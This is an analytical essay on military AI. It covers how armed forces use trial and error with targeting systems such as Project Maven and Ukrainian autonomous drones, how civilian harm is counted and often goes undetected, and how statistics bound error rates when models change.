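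Their argument works best for equipment whose failures are obvious to its users. The crew of a leaking boat know that it leaks and have good reason to complain. But users may think a model is working well even when it mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher, and the people harmed by that mistake are not the ones testing the model.

### Hoijtink's critique

Marijn Hoijtink, a political scientist in Amsterdam, argues that this way of thinking makes military experiments almost impossible to refute. If a prototype works, that justifies buying more, and if it fails, the failure has produced useful data and justifies a better experiment. She draws on the anthropologist Michelle Murphy's study of 1970s development projects in Bangladesh, where the infrastructure for running experiments stayed in place whatever the results were.

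Her main case is a Dutch army data centre, the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, which opened in March 2020. An earlier army unit had wanted to practise collecting intelligence from open sources but had no legal basis for using real data. The pandemic gave the army a reason to go ahead. The centre still had no legal basis, but it began tracking public moods and protest movements, including opponents of vaccination and the Dutch Black Lives Matter movement, and passed its findings to the police and other agencies. After the newspaper NRC Handelsblad revealed this in November 2020, the defence minister defended the centre as "experimental in character", though she later suspended its work.

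The Dutch case also illustrates Hoijtink's complaint that experiments blur the line between developing a technology and using it. The army could call the work a trial, but it was still surveilling real citizens. In her essay for Csernatoni and colleagues, Hoijtink adds that if progress depends on trials in combat, armed forces will come to see wars as opportunities. An American commander has already called the war in Ukraine "our laboratory", according to Airwars. The remark does not show that any state fights, or keeps fighting, in order to test software.

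Hoijtink also argues that the harm from failures falls on people "over there". The Dutch army has said openly that it wants to test new technology in places such as the Sahel, partly because the law restricts it less abroad. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, people who live under an experimental targeting system have not agreed to take part and may not know that it exists. Researchers running a drug trial also usually decide beforehand what results would make them stop.

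Armed forces could answer the charge that experiments cannot fail by defining failure in advance. An army could commit to withdrawing a detector if, say, more than a third of its labels were wrong after a month. Hoijtink relies mainly on speeches, policy papers and project descriptions, which are better evidence of how armed forces justify experiments than of how often they abandon them. But the Dutch centre stopped because of pressure from a newspaper and parliament, and nobody seems to have asked whether its analyses were any good.

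### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the Iran war, Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The memo makes fast trial and error official policy. It sets up seven projects, including one on AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Each project had six months to give its first demonstration, under the standard that "failure accelerates learning and improvement".

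Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people intend, but in an office memo it could also mean agreement between departments. On either reading, he accepted that some systems would go into use before everyone was satisfied with them.

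The strategy requires that forces be able to use the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also orders officials to remove "blockers" in a list of areas that includes testing, evaluation and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth sees testing itself as an obstacle, though the order could also mean making tests faster. A new board can waive any requirement that is not set by statute, which includes many of the Pentagon's own safeguards.

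Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the strategy as the third such plan in four years. The memo gives the headline some basis, since it redefines "responsible AI" mainly as AI that gives objective answers and is free of supplier restrictions on lawful military use.

The memo also calls for feedback from operators "within days not years", which would let engineers correct mistakes sooner if operators notice them. It orders officials to measure how quickly systems reach the field, how long each cycle takes, how much people use the systems and what effect they have on missions. Budgets will depend mainly on use and effect. The memo does not mention wrong strikes or harm to civilians. An office could include them under "mission impact", but the memo does not require this, and a project leader who spends an extra month looking for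 errors will look slow on the required measures.

### Maven in Somalia and at Barisha

Project Maven was following this approach long before 2026. The Pentagon set up its team in April 2017, and by December US forces were using its first models. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book, recounts that they were used at Baledogle, among other places, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. By then, the United States had been fighting a covert campaign in the country for more than a decade, mainly against the Islamist group al-Shabaab.

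Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". The risk was lower for the team, because a mistake in Somalia was less likely to cause a scandal or endanger a major operation, but it was no lower for a Somali under the drone. This is close to what Hoijtink had argued four years earlier from much thinner evidence.

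The first models performed poorly. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, calls the algorithms tested in Somalia "erratic". Manson reports that the first generation's accuracy sometimes fell below 10% in unfamiliar terrain, though this figure may not apply to Somalia. A weak model may do little harm if analysts treat its labels as hints and keep watching the video themselves, but no public record shows whether analysts at Baledogle did this.

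By October 2019 Maven was also supporting operations in Syria. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, it detected a vehicle that US forces attacked near the village of Barisha. The vehicle was about 300 metres from the compound, so a commander with troops there had reason to worry about it.

An engineer reviewing Maven's performance that night would probably have counted the detection as a success, because there was a vehicle and the human observers had missed it. If the survivor, Barakat, was right that the men in it were farm labourers, the mistake was in judging who was inside. A better detector would not have prevented that mistake, and might even have led to more such attacks by finding more vehicles. The useful change would have been to tactics, such as requiring some further sign of hostility before attacking a newly detected vehicle. But the US military rejected Barakat's claim,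 so officially there was no mistake to learn from. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

In November 2026 Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after, in an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept. The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The table takes its counts from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

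| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes (minimum) | 39 | 52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

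Airwars builds its counts from outside the military. Its sources include official statements, Somali news reports, photographs, videos and social media posts, according to The War Horse, an American news site. The totals depend on which strikes are counted. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years, but an archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. This is probably because the page includes only strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out, while the new analysis includes all alleged strikes. According to the same page, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019. If the methods changed when Airwars took over, that could have affected the later period more than the earlier one.

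Even perfect counts could not isolate Maven's effect, because the rules changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the deaths per strike, or both.

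The new designation came about nine months before Maven, so the period before Maven includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. A month-by-month count would help, because strikes between March and December 2017 took place under the looser rules but without Maven. If harm had already risen by that summer, Maven would be a less likely cause. Even with that count, nobody outside the military knows in which of the 153 later strikes Maven was used. There is also no obvious comparison group, since Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month.

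Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and the difficulty of drawing firm conclusions. He also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. Asked about the findings, Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", which does not address the Somali numbers. The analysis does not support the claim that Maven saved lives in Somalia, nor does it show that Maven led to more deaths. One would expect strikes to rise with a system built to find more targets faster, but also with looser rules.

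### When trial and error teaches

After nine years of Maven, the public record does not show whether it made strikes in its first theatre more or less accurate. This is partly because of secrecy, but there are signs that the military itself often lacked the information needed to tell. Trial and error reduces mistakes only if somebody notices them, traces them to a cause, reports them and changes something as a result. If each of these four steps worked half the time, only about one mistake in sixteen would lead to a change.

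Mistakes are hard to see from the air. On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven arrived, a US strike hit a vehicle near the Somali town of El Buur. The next day US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, as The Intercept (2019) reports. A year later U.S. Africa Command (2019) admitted that the strike had killed two civilians, a woman and a child. It learned this from a review that its commander ordered because strikes had increased and Amnesty International and Congress kept asking about civilian deaths. Nobody has said whether Maven played a part in the strike. But anyone judging the command's targeting by its records during that year would have counted El Buur as a complete success.

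By 2020 the command had acknowledged four civilian deaths in Somalia, all from strikes in 2018 and 2019. Airwars counts at least 79 for roughly the same two years. Even if Airwars is wrong about many of them, the command was probably learning from only a small part of its mistakes. The problem persists. The Guardian (2026) found that a US strike on the town of Jamaame killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children, and that six months later there was no sign of an investigation.

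Finding the cause of a mistaken strike requires a record of how the strike came about. In February 2024 a US strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. US forces attacked more than 85 targets that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to find targets for those attacks. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. When asked whether AI was to blame, a spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication that it had been used, and then that the military could not tell whether this was one of the strikes the officer had meant.

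Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose the target. An engineer could learn nothing about a model from these assessments, even when the military admits a mistake. The military could keep better records. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI. If the military kept that notice and the model's version in the target's records through the damage assessment, investigators could at least separate the strikes that used AI from those that did not.

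Reports also have to arrive in time to be useful. In August 2026, a Pentagon report required by Congress accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) notes that the military has still not accounted for dozens of other victims from 2025. An admission after a year or more still matters to the families, but by then a force that installs new models within a month of their release may have replaced the software it used at the time of the strike.

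Somebody must then act on the report, which did not happen with the analyst's note about the school in Minab. Acting on it may mean changing a rule or a database rather than the model, or withdrawing a system that people like using. The officers and companies who run an experiment have little reason to stop it, so that decision is safer with someone whose budget and career do not depend on the experiment.

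These conditions are much easier to meet for some mistakes than for others. If a model misses a launcher, the troops the launcher fires at will complain the same day and give the engineers a clear example to work with. Ukrainian drone makers get similarly quick reports when an enemy jammer brings down their aircraft. If a model helps to kill a farm worker, the only people who know of the mistake may be relatives who have no way of reaching the engineers. Repeated cycles will therefore tend to make a system better at finding targets, with much less pressure to make it better at sparing people who are not targets. To change that, the military would have to look for wrong strikes as actively as it looks for launchers, by interviewing survivors and checking its own files against outside counts such as those of Airwars.

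## Rapid adaptation in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia improve their drones by using them and fixing what goes wrong, much as the United States improved Maven. But each side also tries to make the other's drones fail, so an improvement may stop helping once the enemy counters it. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) reports that the two countries produce several million drones a year. A growing number of these can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact.

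### From jamming to onboard guidance

The most common Ukrainian-built drones are small FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, often straight into the target. They depend on a radio link, which jammers drown out. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews and covers the war up to about the end of 2024, reports that Russia uses portable jammers to protect 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target and larger equipment to cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, and hills or buildings can block the signal.

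Developers responded with terminal guidance, which lets the drone steer itself over the last stretch of flight. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, then selects it on the screen. The software stores the target's image and steers towards the target even if it moves or the link breaks. If the pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's range, jamming the link no longer protects the target. Both sides have worked increasingly on such drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one in 200 of its total for the year. Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates large-scale use to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front.

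Defenders then had to deceive the software instead of cutting the link, using decoys and camouflage that can fool both models and people. Ukrainian engineers respond by continually retraining their models on recent footage, and have extended the range at which a drone recognises a target from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. The Ukrainian firm ZIR System sells software that detects targets by itself. The firm is working towards a drone that would fly to a set zone, find targets there and attack them without a link to an operator.

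Armies can also counter jamming in ways that keep the pilot connected. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Russia first used them at scale, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), and it has also built mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another. With either method, the pilot can still break off an attack at the last moment. But a cable is of little use to a drone that flies 200 kilometres, so longer-range drones have a greater need for onboard guidance.

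Published figures cover only parts of this cycle. Fitting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month. In August 2025, equipment that units had ordered through a state marketplace took 10 days on average to arrive, according to *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025). A foreign firm may need much longer to adapt. The US company Skydio had designed its X2 drone to American military requirements from the early 2010s, and the drone struggled under Russian jamming. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a drone that could withstand it. These figures don't cover how often a drone's software changes, or whether anyone retests the drone after a change.

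### Russia's parallel cycle

In the autumn of 2025 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's forces, examined a captured Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that the drone neither sent nor received signals, so the Ukrainians could not have jammed it. By August 2026 he was reporting that new versions of two Russian strike drones, the Geran and the Molniya, had onboard target recognition and terminal guidance, and that Russia was using them extensively. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* also describes AI in the strike drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, where a recognition error is more likely to kill civilians than one at the front.

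Russia seems to be worse at learning from its own footage. Analysts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) describe its data systems as a patchwork that mostly serves senior commanders. Russia had also relied heavily on Western servers, and it now has to build its own cloud storage or get it from a partner.

Most of this information comes from Ukrainians who take captured drones apart and from Western analysts. Examining a captured drone can show what its software can do, but not whether its crew had orders to pick each target themselves.

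Russia's progress also gives Ukraine a reason to automate its defences. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that interceptor drones already destroy Shahed attack drones autonomously, and that one developer can automate 95% of the process. Autonomy is easier to justify here than in an attack on people, because the target has no crew. It still carries some risk, since air defence crews have shot down airliners.

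### Who changes the drones

More than 200 Ukrainian companies are developing AI-enabled drones, and front-line troops use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems, according to Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre. Many of the companies sell only a small guidance module that fits other makers' drones. The cheapest module from one such company, The Fourth Law, costs $150. These modules have to work with many aircraft. *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that Ukraine used 400 types of drone in a single month. With so many combinations, a unit may be the first to try a particular module on a particular drone. Foreign companies also supply guidance systems, including Auterion, which is providing 33,000 kits with the Pentagon's support, according to UNITED24 Media.

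Brave1, the state's defence-technology programme, runs the marketplace where military units order equipment from firms. It also offers the Dataroom, a secure platform built with Palantir and several Ukrainian agencies, where more than 100 companies train models on data from the war.

Sometimes very few people label the combat video. Label Your Data, a company that does this work, says its staff labelled footage of their home towns, Bucha and Irpin, while Russia occupied them in early 2022. The project started with five people and later had only one full-time employee, who now checks volunteers' labels. The developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press said that footage varies greatly in quality, and one called labelling and cleaning it, along with training the model, the most expensive part of the work.

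The labelled data is now used outside Ukraine. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a second platform, Avengers Labs, with 5 million annotated frames. In March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would let allies train drone software on its battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Partners can train models on the platform without direct access to sensitive information. In August the UK government announced that Britain would be the first international partner to use Avengers Labs. One early project combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables to protect a British defence site from intruders, including protesters. The people who collected the data at the front probably did not expect this use. Enabled Intelligence, an American labelling company, has also added Ukrainian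 drone footage to the datasets it offers, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

### How much the guidance helps

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which estimates that drones without onboard guidance hit their targets about 10 to 20% of the time and drones with it about 70 to 80%. A unit with guided drones may therefore need one or two per target instead of eight or nine. The estimates are based on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems. CSIS says onboard guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its two ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times.

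The comparison also depends on the pilot. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without guidance. Guided drones would hit only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as these pilots do. If commanders give the new drones to their best crews, some of the apparent gain comes from the crews' skill. A proper test would give similar pilots drones with and without guidance, against similar targets and jamming, and count every launch.

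Developers' claims do not always match users' experience. One widely used system can supposedly hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. But a pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. The claim and the pilot's account may refer to different products or versions. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, wants standard benchmarks for battlefield performance. The Strategist also says buyers need them, because not all the early systems worked.

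Tsvok says that the AI in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, detects about 70% of enemy hardware, taking about 2.2 seconds per target. The 70% figure does not cover false detections. Hit rates also don't measure whether the target was the right one, because a drone that accurately strikes the wrong car still counts as a hit.

Even so, there is a good case that adaptation has helped Ukraine. Russia has far more soldiers, and every task a drone takes over keeps a Ukrainian out of direct fire. Hunder quotes a pilot called Mex, who attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said his unit "simply could not hit it" without onboard guidance. AI-guided drones have also disrupted Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front, and by the spring of 2026 the Russian offensive had lost momentum. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing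 the war in Ukraine* gives more credit to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery than to drones alone. Onboard guidance probably helped, but nobody has measured its effect separately.

### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, gives units points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and each piece of equipment they destroy. Units spend the points on Brave1's marketplace. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, says in The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), "The more you destroy, the more you receive." More than 400 units have joined, and in less than a year they ordered over 500,000 drones with their points, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. The scheme recorded 820,000 targets hit and 240,000 confirmed kills in 2025.

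The scheme lets the state quickly redirect its pilots by changing how many points each target is worth. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that in August 2025 a Russian tank was worth 8 points and a Russian drone pilot 25. That autumn officials doubled the points for soldiers, because Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of infantry forward. Units also earn points for reconnaissance and rescues, and more for innovative uses of unmanned systems.

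The points also help the state choose between technologies, which may prevent the "mutation without selection" that Kaushal and Louth feared. Units spend their points on what they think works, and Brave1 uses the confirmed hits to analyse how each technology performs.

The same mechanism probably favours autonomy. If better guidance brings more hits, the units that have it earn more points and can buy more of it. Other units then have a reason to copy them. Human control can therefore shrink without anyone arguing for it, though the strength of this effect is unknown.

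A unit must support each claim with at least two videos. The Washington Post describes two videos that the Spartan Brigade submitted in April 2026, which the newspaper could not verify. In the first, from the attacking drone, a Russian soldier throws his hands above his head and begins to run. In the second, from another drone, he lies motionless. The law protects soldiers who surrender, but a frightened man may also raise his hands for a moment before running, without meaning to surrender. The videos can show that a drone hit somebody, but not whether the pilot should have broken off the attack.

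Russian soldiers sometimes surrender to drones, so it matters whether a unit earns more for capturing a soldier than for killing one, but the full list of rewards is secret. Units also have no reason to submit video of a strike that turned out to have killed a civilian, so an analysis of confirmed hits will tend to omit such strikes.

### How the operator's part shrinks

The table lists the main changes in order, but older and newer drones are in use at the same time, and the change in the last row is still partly a goal.

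| How the drone works | Reason for the change | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot steers it to impact | Starting point | Which object to attack, and whether to break off |
| Software steers the last few hundred metres | Jammers near the target cut the link | Which object to attack, but not whether to break off once the link has gone |
| Software locks on from one or two kilometres | The drone can lock on before it enters the jammed area | Which object to attack, from a less detailed picture |
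| Software detects objects and adjusts the pilot's aim | Pilots get tired and enemies hide | Whether to accept what the software has marked |
| Software searches an area and attacks what it recognises | Targets lie beyond a dependable link | The area, the time and the types of target |

Each change is reasonable for the people who make it. Pilots want their drones to reach their targets, firms want to sell a module that works under jamming, and the ministry wants to lose fewer soldiers. They naturally compare a new version with the previous one, and none of them has to compare the last version with the first, so a small loss of control seems acceptable each time in exchange for many more hits.

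The process is deliberate. Ukrainian officials openly want as much autonomy as improves results, and the defence ministry aims to put AI and computer vision on every front-line drone. But CSIS found that Ukraine had no written strategy for this and no legal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon, which left nobody obliged to decide where autonomy should stop.

Ukraine's official position is that a human must make every decision to strike. CSIS reports that decisions to attack do remain "squarely in the human domain" and that operators can override the software. Developers for Ukraine's National Guard likewise speak of "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The claim that a human decides is fair for ordinary terminal guidance, since the pilot picks the target before the software takes over. If the drone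 then loses its link, the pilot can't call it back, but a gunner can't call back a shell either, and without guidance the drone may come down anywhere.

But an override needs a link, and terminal guidance is meant to work without one. CSIS describes a drone that locks on outside the jammed area and continues "without a human in the loop". The lock-on distance matters because the scene can change before the drone arrives. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds but takes 72 seconds to cover two kilometres. In that time a soldier can surrender or a civilian car can pull up beside the target, and the pilot may be unable to see it or respond.

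The software can also affect the choice of target. Mex explained that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed his aim point while still two or three kilometres from a car, it would adjust to the car. This helps when he wants to hit that car, but when two cars are close together, he may only be choosing a spot on the screen while the software chooses the car. ZIR's list of recognisable targets includes civilian cars and minivans, which raises the same doubt as at Barisha about who is inside.

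Operators' authority is least clear with the Hornet, a drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used over 10,000 of them in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Trench Art (2026) describes them as autonomously hunting for supply trucks. Neither account makes clear whether a person approves each target. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here.

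Some developers have held back from fully automating their weapons. DevDroid, for example, makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it uses a software setting to keep automatic firing off because the system might mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian one. "We can enable it," its representative told the BBC, once troops have given enough feedback to show when it is safe. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has called for global rules on AI weapons. He has also warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

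## Why repeated changes make outcomes hard to predict

A Ukrainian pilot who locks a drone onto a car two kilometres away cannot be sure what the drone will hit. Artillery crews cannot be sure either, because wind and small differences between shells scatter the impacts. But an army can fire thousands of shells on a test range and measure the scatter. It can then predict how often shells of that type will miss by more than 100 metres, even though it cannot predict where the next one will land, and use that rate to decide how close to a school its crews may aim.

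To control the use of force, commanders need to be able to predict how often a system will make errors, even if they can't predict each one. A commander who knows that a system picks the wrong target once in 1,000 strikes, and under what conditions, can decide whether to accept that rate, restrict the system's use, and notice if the rate gets worse. If the rate could be anything from one in 1,000 to one in 20, the commander can do none of this. Each strike still needs its own justification, because a low average error rate doesn't justify firing at something that looks like a school bus.

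An error rate is specific to a model, the people using it and the targets they use it against. When armed forces or their enemy keep changing these, the old rate may no longer apply.

### When the war no longer matches the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Suppose a detector leads to no wrong strikes by day, but 10% of the strikes it leads to at night are wrong. If a tenth of all strikes happen at night, the overall error rate is 1%. If the enemy starts moving only after dark and half the strikes happen at night, the rate rises to 5% with the same software.

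War constantly produces such shifts. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) points out that surroundings change as a conflict goes on, and that a change of uniform can make combatants harder for a model to recognise. The meaning of a picture can also change. Once an army starts launching drones from ordinary lorries, a picture of what used to be a harmless lorry may show a launcher.

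Even a routine software upgrade can shift the data a model receives. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how a hospital's new record-keeping software can format the same information differently and so mislead a diagnostic model. The American move from the target database MIDB to its successor, MARS, could cause a similar problem. For example, if the new system stamped each record with the date of its transfer, entries from the 1990s would look recent.

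Successful strikes also change the data. In the earlier example of 100 real targets among 100,000 objects, about 8% of the detector's flags were right. If the force destroys 80 of those targets, the detector will still flag 18 of the remaining 20 (90%). But it will also flag the same 999 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be right. By July 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command was reportedly telling the White House that his list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". A force in that position should trust new detections less than it did on the first day.

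Engineers can monitor incoming data for signs of a shift. They have reason to, because *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that even models built for aerial and satellite images perform unevenly when conditions change. An alarm would show that the images have changed but not whether the labels are now wrong, and it would not go off for the lorries, which look the same as before.

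### How past strikes steer the next search

Suppose two valleys hide equal numbers of launchers, and a force has 40 hours of drone time a week. In the first week it divides the hours equally and, by luck, finds three launchers in the northern valley and one in the southern. It then divides the hours in proportion to its finds, with 30 in the north and 10 in the south. As long as plenty of launchers remain, it will on average keep finding three times as many in the north, which seems to confirm the plan. Analysts will also label three times as many pictures from the north, so the next model will probably get better at recognising launchers there. If the force had happened to find more launchers in the south in the first week, it would have concentrated there instead, using the same software.

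The staff could catch the mistake by dividing finds by hours, since three finds in 30 hours is the same rate as one in 10. They could also send some flights to places chosen at random. Both remedies are harder to apply when the software decides where to look. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, imagine a system that maintains a picture of activity at sea and chooses which sensors to consult based on where it estimates the picture has gaps. If it overlooks a gap, it will not send a sensor there, and the picture will look complete.

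Strikes also affect the data. When the force attacks a vehicle, it files a damage report that engineers may use to train the next model, while a vehicle the staff never noticed leaves no record. The engineers therefore learn most about objects that the previous model already identified as launchers. No public study seems to have measured how strong this effect is in a real targeting system, but it could occur in any force that retrains its models on data from its own operations.

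### Errors that nobody finds

Feedback would do less damage if forces reliably found out what they had hit. Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. He adds that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them.

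Some outputs may have no correct answer to check them against. If a model labels a vehicle as a tank, somebody can in principle go and look. But Pfaff points out that the result of a plan may not show whether the plan was good, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff compares trust in such a system to a predator's trust in its senses, which only have to help it catch enough prey. The comparison suits the search for launchers, where a force can tolerate missing some, but it is a poor guide to wrong strikes because a predator does not have to answer for killing the wrong animal.

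### What a clean record proves

Even when a force finds every error, a run of strikes without one proves less than it seems to. Suppose that each strike has the same chance *p* of being wrong and that the strikes are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. The chance of *n* clean strikes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on the error rate, one looks for the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

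(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, and the approximation is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean strikes, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a force that struck 13,000 targets would hit 130 wrong ones. O'Connor reports 13,000 for the first month of the Iran war, while the White House count that Klare cites reaches that number after 38 days. The 130 is an upper limit based on the 300 clean strikes, and the true number could be much lower.

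*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before reporting that a drug had none. The answer to the same question also changes the estimated error rate for strikes. If only one wrong strike in five is ever discovered (nobody knows the real figure), the 300 strikes show only that the rate of *discovered* errors is probably below 1%. The rate of all errors could then be as high as 5%, or 650 wrong strikes in 13,000.

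| Strikes in a row with no known error | Upper bound if every error comes to light | Upper bound if one error in five comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% (130 in 13,000) | 5% (650 in 13,000) |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (13 in 13,000) | 0.5% (65 in 13,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (about 1 in 13,000) | 0.05% (about 7 in 13,000) |

Strikes are rarely independent, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose the 300 strikes came in 30 batches of ten, and each batch relied on one section of a database that was either sound or badly out of date. The force would in effect have tested only 30 sections, so its bound would be close to 10%. A few hundred strikes on tanks in open desert are also weak evidence about strikes in a town, even if none of them went wrong.

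A force can still use these numbers to test a claim about its error rate. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, accepts such a claim only if the evaluators set a threshold before testing and the upper bound on the error rate is at or below it. A force that set its threshold at 1% would need about 300 independent, properly investigated strikes without an error. A single error among them would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the claim would fail. Setting the threshold first matters because the force might otherwise be tempted to raise it to 2% after the error.

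### What an update does to old evidence

These calculations assume that the system stays the same while the evidence accumulates. In *R-BED*, any change to the system creates a new claim that needs its own support. If a force replaced its model every 30 days and made ten strikes a day with it, it would reach 300 strikes just as the next version arrived. Hegseth's strategy calls for new commercial models to be ready for use within 30 days of release, though it does not require forces to replace their models that often.

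The old record is still partly useful after an update, since most updates change only part of a system. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much of that record carries over when the makers believe the replacement is better. Their examples come from safety equipment such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems, but the mathematics also applies to targeting.

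Suppose the old model was wrong in 1% of strikes, and the engineers are 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new model errs at the old rate if they are right and in every strike if they are not, so its expected error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. The true risk after even brief testing is much smaller, because a model that was always wrong would fail its first test. But nearly all of the 11% comes from the engineers' 10% doubt, which more experience with the old model cannot reduce.

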